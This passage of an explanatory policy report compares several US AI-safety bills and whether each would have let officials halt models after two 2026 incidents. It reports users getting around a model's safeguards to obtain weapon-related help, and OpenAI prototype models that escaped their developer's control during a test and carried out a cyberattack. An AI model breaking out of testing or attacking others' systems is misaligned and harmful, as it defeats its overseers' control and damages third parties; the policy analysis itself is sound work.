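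Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, according to Hashim. That would matter most when a president did not want to act, because state officials do not answer to the president.

Supporters of preemption argue that a lab should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for one model. Cimino also said that some members of Congress will not vote for AI regulation unless it limits regulation elsewhere. In a September letter to senators published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups instead asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. Their argument is strong while federal enforcement depends on one secretary. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had said in June that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Cimino promised to rewrite the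 draft's preemption language.

### Would they have allowed the June order?

The FRONTIER Act would probably have let Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick take Fable 5 offline. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment, and Amazon's warning about the model's safeguards might have been enough to support one. Lutnick would have had to state what would end the halt, and either let Anthropic fix the problem first or explain in writing why he could not wait. But the actual halt was so short that a provisional order of the same length would also have escaped ordinary court review.

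A final order would have been harder to defend because the bill requires the risk to involve help with a weapon that is "not publicly available," and Anthropic found that other models could reproduce the one attack demonstrated. An evaluator who knew this might not have sent a warning. Lutnick might also have bypassed the bill. Its ban on other methods covers only actions taken substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and his letter instead cited diversion to foreign military intelligence.

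The Kill Switch Act would not have allowed an order to suspend Fable, because no covered incident had occurred. Fable had answered requests from people who got around its safeguards, which is misuse rather than a model acting on its own. But the bill would not change export controls, so Lutnick could still have sent the same letter. The Senate draft might have allowed a halt, though it is unclear whether a power to block a release covers a model that had already been on sale for three days.

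Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed to show a judge an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage. Commerce would probably have lost, because independent experts were unimpressed by Amazon's finding. Accounts differ on whether Lutnick could have used his letter instead. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls.

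### Would they have allowed an order against OpenAI in July?

The FRONTIER Act fits the July incident better than current law because it covers internal use. The models escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which the bill lists. The harm was far below $1 billion, but the secretary would have to show only a foreseeable risk of that much damage. OpenAI's quick response would have been a bigger obstacle, because once it shut down the prototype, the danger from that model was no longer clearly "present or impending." The secretary could still have tried to restrict further tests until OpenAI had a more secure environment.

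OpenAI would also have had to report the loss of control, and the under secretary could then have ordered a special assessment. With luck, an evaluator who already had access to OpenAI's records might have noticed the warning signs that its staff saw in late May.

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not have covered the break-in. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the models were taking a test. The government could argue that the test ended when they broke into someone else's computers. It would have a good case, but a lab facing a shutdown would contest it. The text is dated July 13, before the public knew about the break-in, so the drafters may not have considered models breaking out of a test. The exclusion also weakens the 15-day reporting rule. Without the exclusion, OpenAI might have had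 to report the behavior its staff saw in May by mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

The power to block a release in the Senate draft would have had no effect on a prototype OpenAI never meant to release, though the Commerce Department could have demanded proof of reasonable precautions. Under Anthropic's draft, an escaped model and a cyberattack are both grounds for an order, but a judge would probably have refused one once OpenAI had stopped the tests.

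### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. Trahan has since released a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) groups the act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model.

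Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the Kill Switch Act this year. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still lists kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. The Senate bill seemed close on September 10, but talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

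Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the draft and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also conceded that the preemption language was too broad, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), and promised to lobby in person for strong rules over the coming months.

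A new Congress convenes in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. They will also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
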